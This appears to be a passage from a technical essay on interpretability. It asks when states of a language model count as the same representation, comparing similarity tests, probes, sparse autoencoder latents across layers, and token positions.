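Drayson raises the possibility that some states don't need non-semantic typing, which classifies states by something other than their content. Thoughts need it because two thoughts about the same thing can affect behavior differently. Lois Lane, for example, represents one man both as Superman and as Clark Kent, and the two representations lead her to behave differently. If lower-level states with the same content never differed in this way, content alone could classify them. That would be too coarse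 for language models, because any two states that represented truth would count as the same representation, and a developer would still not know whether a probe for one would work on the other.

The basic rule is therefore incomplete, though not circular. It gives an answer only after someone has chosen the contexts, the measure of difference and the tolerance, and people make those choices with particular contents in mind. A researcher interested in truth will measure changes in "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers and probably ignore changes in punctuation. This does not beg the question as long as she fixes her choices before she looks at what the resulting groups seem to represent.

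## Which tests of sameness do interpretability researchers use?

Swapping one state for another and comparing the outputs takes extra model runs for every pair of states and every context. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use a test that needs less compute, such as measuring the angle between two vectors. Researchers commonly use six tests, and two states can pass one and fail another.

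### The six tests

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity tests whether the vehicle, meaning the vector itself, is the same, because the formula contains nothing about what the vectors represent or what later layers do with them. A score means little without a baseline. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that random vectors in $n$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the angle is about 73 degrees.

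Activation correlation compares how two latents respond to the same inputs. If $a_u(s)$ is the activation of latent $u$ on input $s$ and $\bar a_u$ is its average, then

$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)(a_v(s) - \bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s) - \bar a_v)^2}}$$

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used this formula to match latents between checkpoints and accepted a match only if $r$ was at least 0.5. The test compares content, or at least the information a state carries. Its result depends on the sample of inputs, so a latent for Paris and a latent for capital cities would correlate perfectly on texts that mention no other capital.

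Researchers also check whether the written labels of two latents mean the same thing. This test also concerns content, but only as the labeller describes it, and latents that differ greatly can share a short label. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, wanted to check whether matched latents in image models keep their labels, but the available annotations covered too few latents to tell.

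In a crosscoder, two states count as the same if they have the same index in a shared dictionary. Let $m$ range over the layers or models that the crosscoder covers. Latent $k$ has one activation $z_k$ for all of them, but a separate output vector $d_k^m$ for each:

$$z_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_m w_k^m \cdot h^m\Big), \qquad \hat h^m = c^m + \sum_k z_k \, d_k^m$$

Here $h^m$ is the activation at $m$, $\hat h^m$ is its reconstruction, and $b_k$ and $c^m$ are constants. The shared index is an assumption built into the tool, so it is not evidence about vehicle, content or processing until someone examines the vectors $d_k^m$ or intervenes on them.

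A test of equal effect compares what happens when a researcher removes each latent. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output after removing one latent, and $\delta'$ the change after removing its proposed match. Li sums over a set of images and calculates

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. This test concerns processing role and is the most similar of the six to the swap test.

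Finally, a researcher can learn a map from one activation space to another. Given activations $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ for the same inputs, she looks for the map $\varphi$ in some permitted set $\Phi$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert \varphi(h_A(x)) - h_B(x) \rVert^2$$

A good fit shows that the two spaces share the structure that the maps in $\Phi$ preserve. If a researcher also uses the map to transplant states and checks the model's outputs, she also tests whether the states play the same role in processing.

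| Test | What it concerns | A claim that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Vehicle | The truth direction at layer 30 is the one from layer 20 |
| Activation correlation | Content, as information carried | This latent already existed early in training |
| Similar labels | Content, as described | Both models have a latent for legal language |
| Shared index | Nothing by itself | Fine-tuning kept this latent |
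| Equal effect | Processing role | Removing either latent does the same thing |
| Learned map | Vehicle, up to the permitted maps; processing role if tested by intervention | Two models represent truth in the same way |

### Two cases in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and a quantity $z$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. At layer 20 the activation is $z(1, 0)$. A later layer cancels that component and writes the same value along the other axis, so at layer 30 the activation is $z(0, 1)$. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but the value along the first at layer 20 equals the value along the second at layer 30 for every statement, so the correlation between these values is 1. A researcher would therefore count two representations of truth using cosine but only one using correlation.

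Now suppose that the activation is $z(1, 0)$ both before and after fine-tuning, but the original model adds $z$ to the score for the answer "TRUE" and the tuned model subtracts it. Cosine and correlation are both 1. Removing the component has opposite effects in the two models, so $\delta' = -\delta$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, which is worse than the score of 1 for a match with no effect. A developer could still use the old direction to detect true statements, but steering with it would push the tuned model's answers the wrong way.

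### Reading vectors and writing vectors

A further complication for cosine similarity is that a quantity can have two vectors in the same layer. The writing vector is what the model adds to the activation as the quantity increases. The reading vector is what a probe or a later layer multiplies the activation by to recover the quantity. In a sparse autoencoder, each latent's encoder row is a reading vector and its decoder direction is a writing vector. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they have the same number of entries. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites work that adds probe weights to activations as if they were steering vectors.

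The two vectors differ when the activation also carries something else. Suppose that the model writes $z$ along (1, 0) and a second quantity $c$ along (1, 1). The activation is then

$$h = z(1, 0) + c(1, 1) = (z + c,\; c)$$

The first coordinate is a mixture of $z$ and $c$. To recover $z$, a probe has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so the reading vector is (1, −1). Its cosine with the writing vector is 0.71, even though both vectors are for the same quantity in the same layer.

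If further training moves $c$ to (1, −1) and leaves the direction of $z$ unchanged, the activation becomes $(z + c, -c)$ and the reading vector for $z$ becomes (1, 1). The old and new writing vectors for $z$ then have a cosine of 1, while its old and new reading vectors have a cosine of 0. If instead $c$ stays along (1, 1) but the model now writes $z$ along (0, −1), the old reading vector (1, −1) still recovers $z$ exactly, even though the old and new writing vectors for $z$ are perpendicular.

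The truth probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted is a reading vector. The difference of means that Du and colleagues used estimates a writing vector, provided that other quantities average out between the true and false statements. A low cosine between directions found by these two methods therefore doesn't show that the model's truth direction has changed. A probe can also stop working after fine-tuning because the direction of some other quantity has changed and now affects the probe's output.

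Li tested this disagreement directly by copying each autoencoder and shuffling the encoder rows among the latents. Every latent kept its decoder direction, so each pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test of equal effect. The reason is clear from the difference between what two latents add to the layer. Relative to the size of the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

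$$1 + q^2 - 2qc_d\rho$$

where $c_d$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across the inputs, and $q$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths are equal and both cosines are 0.9, the result is 0.38, which already exceeds the limit of 0.25. Both cosines have to reach about 0.94 for such a pair to pass at this layer.

The two kinds of match can also appear at different times during training. Stecher and colleagues found that after 1,000 steps, some latents had nearly their final pattern of activation, though their decoder directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be.

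### Does cosine depend on the choice of coordinates?

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the second coordinate by 0.1, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.995. In a network without normalisation, the later weights could multiply that coordinate by 10 and keep every output the same, so the cosine would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Reading vectors change in the opposite way. Under the general rule given by Yao and colleagues, a change of coordinates that turns each activation $h$ into $Ah$ also turns a writing vector $v$ into $Av$ and a reading vector $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$, which keeps the product $w \cdot h$ the same. If the reading vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same rescaling that made the writing vectors almost parallel turns these into (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.10. The rescaling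 doesn't change the correlation of the values read out or the effect of an intervention.

Normalisation rules out most such changes in a transformer's residual stream. Llama models divide the activation $x$ by its overall size before each block, so up to a constant the block receives $Wx / \lVert x \rVert$, where $W$ is the block's first weight matrix, with the learned scale of each coordinate merged into it. To change coordinates, we multiply everything that writes to the stream by $A$ and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The block then receives

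$$WA^{-1} \frac{Ax}{\lVert Ax \rVert} = \frac{Wx}{\lVert Ax \rVert}$$

This agrees with the original for every $x$ only if $\lVert Ax \rVert$ is a fixed multiple of $\lVert x \rVert$, which we can then absorb into the weights. Only rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform scaling of all coordinates, have this property. (Models also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and we have to adjust it if we scale the coordinates.) Multiplying only the second coordinate by 0.1 fails because it changes the lengths of the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) from 5 to 3.03 and 4.01, and no single scaling factor restores both.

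Every permitted change preserves cosines. The same rotation also has to apply at all layers, because the stream carries earlier components forward by addition. No permitted change therefore alters the cosine between the truth directions at layers 20 and 30 of a Llama model. Some other models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, subtract the average of the coordinates before each block, so the blocks receive nothing along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In those models, researchers should remove that component from two vectors before comparing them.

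But cosines between activations do depend on arbitrary units elsewhere in the network. Just after normalisation, a model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Dividing one of these scales by 10 and multiplying the matching weights by 10 changes the cosines at that point but nothing downstream. The queries and keys that attention compares can be changed even more freely. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every attention score unchanged. The rotary position encoding in many current models allows fewer such changes, but those that remain can still alter the cosines. One of their examples is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. With this method, two models that otherwise have identical outputs could discard the keys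 of different text tokens.

Cosine comparisons between models also depend on the models' coordinates. Rotating the coordinates of only one model changes the cosines between the two without changing either model's outputs. The comparison by Du and colleagues is reasonable because a base model and its fine-tuned version start from the same coordinates, which models trained from scratch do not.

Even when cosine similarity is well defined, it can be a poor measure of whether a model processes two representations similarly. Like raw distance, it doesn't account for how strongly later layers respond to each coordinate.

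### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a replacement for the ordinary inner product, the $u \cdot v$ in the cosine formula. They consider a model's last step, where the probability that text token $y$ follows context $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the vector the model learned for token $y$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every probability the same. The predictions therefore can't determine the angles between the $\gamma$ vectors.

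Park and colleagues use meaning to choose the angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Switching from English to French is separable from switching from male to female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but it isn't separable from switching from English to Russian. A causal inner product is one that makes the vectors of separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that the two concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

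$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the $\gamma$ vectors. Changing coordinates by $A$ changes this matrix in a way that exactly cancels the change in $u$ and $v$.

The same matrix converts a reading vector into a writing vector. For the concept male to female, the reading vector is the average of differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, and multiplying it by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives a steering vector. We can check the idea in the earlier example, where the model writes $z$ along (1, 0) and $c$ along (1, 1). Their reading vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the matrix

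$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes them perpendicular, since $(1, -1)\,M\,(0, 1)^\top = 0$. Multiplying each of them by $M$ gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two writing vectors.

In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues found that most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. When they added the male-to-female steering vector after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. A vector for an unrelated concept, French to Spanish, had little effect on whether the model predicted "king" or "queen".

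Golechha and colleagues object that dividing out the covariance makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. They made up categories from unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and these looked as orderly as real ones. The vectors of "joy" and "sadness", which ought to point in opposite directions, looked just as orderly, as did real categories when the researchers replaced the learned $\gamma$ vectors with random ones. The objection seems right to me about the perpendicular concepts, and it also weakens the steering results. At the last step, the effect of one concept's steering vector on another concept is proportional to the causal inner product of the two, so near-zero side effects only repeat the finding that the concepts are nearly perpendicular.

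Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among the many inner products that satisfy their definition, so they use the simplest. They don't address intermediate layers. Their method also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one concept, and Golechha and colleagues doubt that truthfulness can be defined that way. So the researcher with truth directions at layers 20 and 30 can't yet use the method to compare them.

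### Why a map that can do anything shows nothing

A learned map avoids the problem of coordinates because it can include any change of coordinates needed. But if the map can take any form, the test becomes trivial. If layer 20 has a distinct activation for each statement in a dataset, and so does layer 30, then some one-to-one map takes each statement's activation at layer 20 to its activation at layer 30, whether or not either layer has computed whether the statements are true.

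Intervening on the model doesn't solve the problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher learns an invertible map from the network's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. She then copies their values from a run on one input into a run on another, maps the result back into an activation, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

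Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, each activation identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map can do the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

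Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their proof, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, they obtained perfect scores on untrained Pythia models with random weights.

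An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. They found this suggestive but couldn't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task. A test with linear maps also needs enough data. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues which implies that linear maps can usually match any two sets of activations if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 statements, a perfect linear fit on those statements would not be evidence that the representations are the same.

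The "linear" maps in these experiments were rotations and reflections. Rotating or reflecting a normalised residual stream gives an equivalent one, which is a reason to prefer these maps regardless of how well they score. If the researcher has grounds to think the information is stored in a more complicated way, she can allow more complex maps and report how the score rises with their complexity. She should then run the same maps on an untrained network, since a map that succeeds there does so without using anything the model learned.

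She should also test the map on new kinds of input, because a lookup table would have no entries for them. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with different names. For truth, she could fit the map on statements about cities and test it on statements about chemical elements.

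## Is a direction found in many layers one representation or many?

Suppose the truth directions at layers 20 and 30 are almost parallel. Their high cosine similarity doesn't show how the direction at layer 30 came to resemble the one at layer 20. Several explanations are possible, and they differ in whether an edit at layer 20 would change anything at layer 30.

### Carried forward, rewritten or recomputed

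Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 along the truth direction. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the component of the activation along $d$ at layer 30 is

$$d \cdot x^{30} = d \cdot x^{20} + \sum_{l=21}^{30} d \cdot (a^{l} + f^{l})$$

The first term on the right is what the residual stream contained at layer 20, and the sum is what the next ten layers added. A layer can remove the component only by adding its negative.

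Real models sometimes erase a vector that an earlier layer wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a four-layer model in which one attention head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream and six of the eight heads in a later layer write in the opposite direction. Only 12% of the first head's output remained after the later layer's attention block. When the experimenters stopped the six heads from reading that output, 91% remained, so most of the erasure was a response to the vector itself. Erasing can help because old values can interfere with later steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and has to reset intermediate values to zero for this reason.

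After an erasure, a model can write along the same direction again, either by using a copy elsewhere in the residual stream or by recomputing the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why a model might compute something twice. An attention head at layer 10 can read earlier positions only as they are after layer 9. If the model doesn't compute some fact at the position of "France" until layer 15, the head has to compute it separately, and the same information arises at two depths.

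To tell these cases apart, the researcher can remove the truth component at layer 20 and measure what is left at layer 30. She replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h - m)\,d$$

where $m$ is the average of $d \cdot h$ over true and false statements, and lets the remaining layers run. She also needs to measure the component at a layer in between during a normal run. Suppose that it has size 4 at layer 20, counted from the average. The possible histories then give different results:

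| What happens after layer 20 | Layer 25, normal run | Layer 30, normal run | Layer 30, after removal at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Erased, then rewritten from a copy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Erased, then recomputed from other information | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carried forward, and recomputed as well | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Carried forward, with a backup | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The copy in the second row was made after layer 20. An older copy would survive the removal and give the same values as recomputation, so the researcher would have to find and remove it too. In the last row, a later layer writes along $d$ only when the component is missing. Someone who looked only at the final column would mistake this backup for recomputation. Real results will usually be less clear-cut, because a model can carry part of a component and recompute the rest.

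### The same direction with less influence

Suppose the truth component has size 4 at both layer 20 and layer 30, while the length of the whole activation grows from 10 to 40. Normalisation divides the activation by its length (up to a constant), so the block after layer 20 receives 4/10 = 0.4 along the truth direction, and the block after layer 30 receives 4/40 = 0.1.

The two directions have a cosine of 1, but the later block gets a quarter of the signal. To have the same influence there, the component would have to grow to 16, or the later block would need weights four times as large along that direction. These numbers are invented, but Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of the activations does increase with depth in the models they measured.

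### One autoencoder for every layer

To see how long information lasts in the residual stream, Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all layers of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. A latent can therefore be active at one layer and inactive at the next, unlike in a crosscoder. The autoencoder described each activation with 32 active latents, drawn from a dictionary with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Most experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

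Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single prompt, most latent activations were confined to one layer. They had expected a latent that switches on at a token to stay on at later layers, as it should if layers mostly carry information forward. One reason was that whole activations at adjacent layers are similar, and more so in larger models. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports high correlations between successive layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

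They measured how far a latent's activity spreads over layers, rather than counting the layers at which it fires. For latent $j$ and text token $t$, they took the share of the total activation that falls at each layer,

$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(x_t^{l})}{\sum_{l'} z_j(x_t^{l'})}$$

and calculated the variance of the layer number under these shares. A latent that fires only at layer 3 for one word and only at layer 9 for another has a variance of 0 for each word. If the two words count equally, the pooled variance is 9.

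Over 10 million text tokens, the average latent's pooled variance across layers was between 54 and 88 per cent of the variance for all latents together. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the latent's pooled variance. So the same latent is active at many layers, but usually at different layers for different tokens.

These percentages could come from latents that last for several layers. A latent that is equally active at $n$ adjacent layers has a variance of $(n^2 - 1)/12$. In a model with 24 layers, activity spread evenly over all of them has a variance of about 48. If a latent's pooled variance is 70 per cent of that, a run of roughly two to six layers would have 1 to 10 per cent of the pooled variance. The plots for individual prompts do show many latents confined to one layer, but the averages are consistent with others lasting longer.

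A latent can also switch off while its direction is still in the stream. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest latents, and Lawson and colleagues standardised the activations before encoding them. In the example above, a component of constant size would shrink to a quarter of its former share and could drop out of the top 32 without any layer erasing it. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which a layer did erase the component.

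Alternatively, the dictionary might contain several versions of one latent, each for a different layer. Lawson and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents' directions. Many near-copies should have produced a cluster of pairs with high cosine similarity, as they did in an artificial dictionary built from noisy duplicates, but the researchers found few such pairs. The check wouldn't detect latents that carry the same content along different directions.

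The model might also gradually move information to new directions from layer to layer. To correct for this drift, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, which uses a learned map for each layer to translate that layer's activations into the form they take at the final layer. They expected latents to stay active across more layers after the translation. For single text tokens, activity did spread somewhat more across layers, but the pooled figure fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, and many latents still fired at only one layer. Drift that these maps can undo therefore doesn't explain most of the switching. However, because researchers fit the maps to reproduce the model's final predictions, a map may also perform some of the later layers' computation.

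### Pairing latents between layers

Researchers more often train a separate autoencoder for each layer and then look for pairs. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match that compares the autoencoders' weights and needs no text. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the decoder directions of latents at two layers, the method chooses the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

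$$\sum_i \lVert \theta_i u_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)} v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_j$ are the thresholds above which each latent fires. (They usually included the encoder weights as well, but the decoder alone did about equally well.) The thresholds rise with the length of the activations, so multiplying by them puts each direction on the scale of its own layer. The method therefore compares size as well as angle.

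Balagansky and colleagues tested whether paired latents mean the same thing by asking a language model to compare their machine-written descriptions, taken from the website Neuronpedia, and grade each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. In a Gemma 2 model with 26 layers, almost no pairs counted as the same before layer 10, but the proportion rose after that. When they followed latents forward from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. They suspect that the poor results in early layers are partly due to the autoencoders, whose average number of active latents fluctuates between 59 and 141 in the first five layers.

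They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, passed each latent's value to its partner, and decoded the result as if it were the next layer's activation. From layer 10 onward, this worsened the model's predictions only slightly. But reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without pairing did at least as well in their comparison at layers 20 and 21. The skipping test therefore shows that neighbouring layers are similar, but adds little evidence that the individual pairs are correct.

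A one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, even one that has just appeared or is about to vanish. If two latents merge into one, at least one of them gets an unrelated partner. The only sign that paired latents are unrelated is a large distance between their weights. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents don't match one-to-one.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the requirement that latents match one to one across layers. For each latent at a layer's output, they searched the previous layer's output, the attention block and the feed-forward block, and found the most similar decoder direction in each. A latent counts as translated if it closely resembles one in the previous layer but none in the two blocks, and as processed if it resembles one in the previous layer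 and one in a block. It counts as newborn if it resembles only one in a block, and its origin is unexplained if it resembles none.

This method allows for splitting, because several later latents can share a predecessor. It handles merging less well, since it gives each latent only its best match in each place. It also searches backwards, so it doesn't record earlier latents that vanish. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) instead looks for triples in which a latent already in the stream and one in the feed-forward block's update jointly predict a later latent.

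Laptev and colleagues tested their matches on texts by checking which predecessors were active when a latent fired. In the Gemma model, the largest group of latents had no active predecessor, which they attribute to sporadic firing or matching errors. Translated latents became more common in about the last ten layers. The same latent could also fall into different groups in different contexts, coming from the previous layer at one token and from the attention block at another, so its origin has to be determined separately for each token.

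They then removed the predecessors to see whether the later latent still fired, which is a one-layer version of the test at layers 20 and 30. Removing the closest match was more effective at stopping it than removing one of the five closest at random, so similarity between directions is some guide to which latents cause the later one to fire. When a latent had several active predecessors, they usually had to remove all of them to stop it firing. Often it kept firing even then, so the method had missed some of its causes.

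Meaning can drift along a chain of latents even when each one matches the next well. One latent at layer 12 has the label "mentions of London and its associated contexts". Other researchers had found that steering with it produced text about fashion, and its chain of predecessors leads back to latents for fashion. A latent for weddings leads back to official meetings and agreements. Changes in direction can add up across layers. If each direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the next, the cosine between the first and third can be as low as 0.28, and between the first and fourth as low as −0.35, which means the first and fourth point in partly opposite directions.

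*ReSAE* (2026) trains each later autoencoder only on the part of the later activation that a linear map plus a constant cannot predict from the earlier one. It does this because, when several dictionaries contain the same information, replacing latents at several layers at once can duplicate or cancel that information. The method avoids counting a component twice when it is carried from one layer to the next. But a component that layer 30 recomputes has the same value for each statement as the one at layer 20, so the map can predict it too, and the method will treat the two as one.

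### Do persistent latents keep their meaning?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report that latents whose directions persist across layers also keep their meaning. They matched latents between adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, scored each pair by how far the similarity of its directions exceeded that of random vectors, and compared the two latents' Neuronpedia labels. Average label similarity was 0.682 for pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 standard deviations above chance. In a Gemma 2 model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

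The difference is large, and the agreement isn't automatic, because each layer's latents are labelled separately. But Cho and colleagues also found that the strongly persistent pairs were "overwhelmingly" latents that respond to a single word, mostly proper names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Such latents are more persistent and easier to label. Between the first two layers of GPT-2 small, single-word latents scored 10.7 standard deviations above chance, against 4.0 for the others. The label contained the word that most strongly activated the latent for 64 per cent of single-word latents but only 8 per cent of the others. Two labels that both contain "Cruz" will score as similar on any measure of text similarity, whereas two vague labels for a mixed latent may not, even if the latent hasn't changed.

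The comparison could therefore have had the same result even if persistence were unrelated to meaning within either group. A better test would compare strong and weak pairs separately among single-word latents and among the rest, using a stable definition of the groups. Only two latents in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and two in layer 6 meet the study's strict criteria for single-word latents, so the inspection that found three names in those layers must have used a looser standard.

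Matching labels also reveal little about how the model uses a latent. A latent for "Cruz" at one layer could help the model repeat the name, while one at the next layer helps it choose a verb, and both would have the same label. So the result supports the claim that some persistent directions, mainly those for names, keep responding to the same word. It doesn't show whether a truth direction keeps its content, since truth doesn't correspond to any one word.

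The study also shows how much estimates of persistence depend on the criterion for a match. In the Gemma model, 82.8 per cent of latents in the first layer had no match in the second layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, but after the third layer the proportion was below 5 per cent. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no pairs of latents with the same meaning before layer 10 of a Gemma model from the same family. The two results are compatible because a cosine of 0.3 is a loose standard, and two latents with different meanings can meet it.

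### Three ways to count

The component at layer 30 might be the same vehicle that layer 20 wrote, persisting through the layers between. This view predicts the first row of the earlier table, where removing the component at layer 20 leaves nothing at layer 30, and doubling it at layer 20 adds 4 at layer 30. But later layers can't address early features individually, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. If layers 20 and 30 each add 4 along the truth direction, the stream holds 8, and nothing marks which 4 came from layer 20.

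Alternatively, there is one type of representation, with a separate instance at each layer. Instances belong to the same type if the model uses them in the same way, regardless of how they arose, so a recomputed component can belong to the same type as the original. If this view is right, the direction from either layer should be able to replace the other, after rescaling, without changing the output much, and pushing the activation towards "true" should have the same kind of effect at both layers.

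The argument for distinct vehicles is that different components read each layer. The blocks after layer 20 and those after layer 30 have different weights and may use the same direction for different purposes. In Shea's later terms, this would be one vehicle under two syntactic types. If the vehicles are distinct, interventions at the two layers should have different kinds of effect, even after correcting for activation length.

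Cho and colleagues removed single-word latents from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and found that the effect depended on the layer. Removal in the last quarter of the layers lowered the model's score for the word 13 to 30 times as much as removal in the first quarter, depending on the autoencoder. Removal in the first quarter disrupted the layers that followed about 7 to 16 times as much as removal in the last quarter. But an early change has more layers left to disrupt, so some difference in disruption would appear even if every layer used the direction in the same way.

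The choice of autoencoder also affects the size of these effects. Cho and colleagues compared two latents for the fragment "al", one from each of two autoencoders at the same layer of the same model. Removing one latent lowered the score by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72. Because effects can differ about sevenfold within a single layer, unequal effects at two layers are weak evidence that the model has two separate representations.

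The argument from different readers also leaves out how much the readers overlap. In a model with 32 layers, layers 21 to 30 receive only what layer 20 wrote, but layers 31 and 32 receive the sum of what layers 20 and 30 wrote, if nothing has erased layer 20's component. As with Drayson's dilemma, the count depends on which part of the model the researcher has in mind.

If the truth directions at layers 20 and 30 can each replace the other, the most cautious description is that they are two tokens of one type. Claiming that they are a single persisting vehicle also requires the removal test, because only that test can show that the later component depends on the earlier one. The pairing studies make persistence over a few neighbouring layers plausible in the later part of a model, but ten layers is about twice the span over which Balagansky and colleagues found that labels stayed similar.

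Some newer architectures would change the question. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, in which a model stores each layer's output separately and every later layer reads a weighted mixture of the stored outputs:

$$\text{input to layer } l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$ (with the original embedding as $v_0$), and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to 1. Layer 25 could give almost no weight to layer 20's output, while layer 30 gives it a large weight. The truth direction would then be nearly absent from the input to layer 25 and reappear in the input to layer 30, without any layer having erased or recomputed it. In such a model, a probe's failure at layer 25 would be no evidence against a single persisting vehicle, because layer 20's stored output would remain unchanged.

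## Does a direction mean the same at every token position?

Each text token has its own residual stream, so the same direction can occur at many token positions in a language model. If the direction for negative sentiment is active at an adjective and again at a comma, its position may be incidental, or it may determine what is negative, just as a pin's position on a map shows which hospital the pin stands for.

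If a vehicle is whatever matters to processing, then a token position is part of the vehicle whenever the model would process the same vector differently at another position. This is nearly always true in a transformer, if only because a vector near the start of a text can influence more of what follows than one near the end. That follows from the architecture, but it takes experiments to find out whether the position also contributes to the content.

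### How information moves between positions

Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. At position $i$, an attention head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights sum to 1. Leaving out normalisation, the head then adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

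where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine what the head copies and along which directions it writes the copy. Suppose that the adjective "terrible" has a component of size 4 along a direction $d$, and that a later comma gives the adjective a weight of 0.5. The comma gains $2\,W_O W_V d$, while the adjective keeps its 4. If the matrices map $d$ to itself, the same direction now occurs at both positions. If they map it to something else, the comma carries the same information along another direction, and a probe trained on adjectives may miss it.

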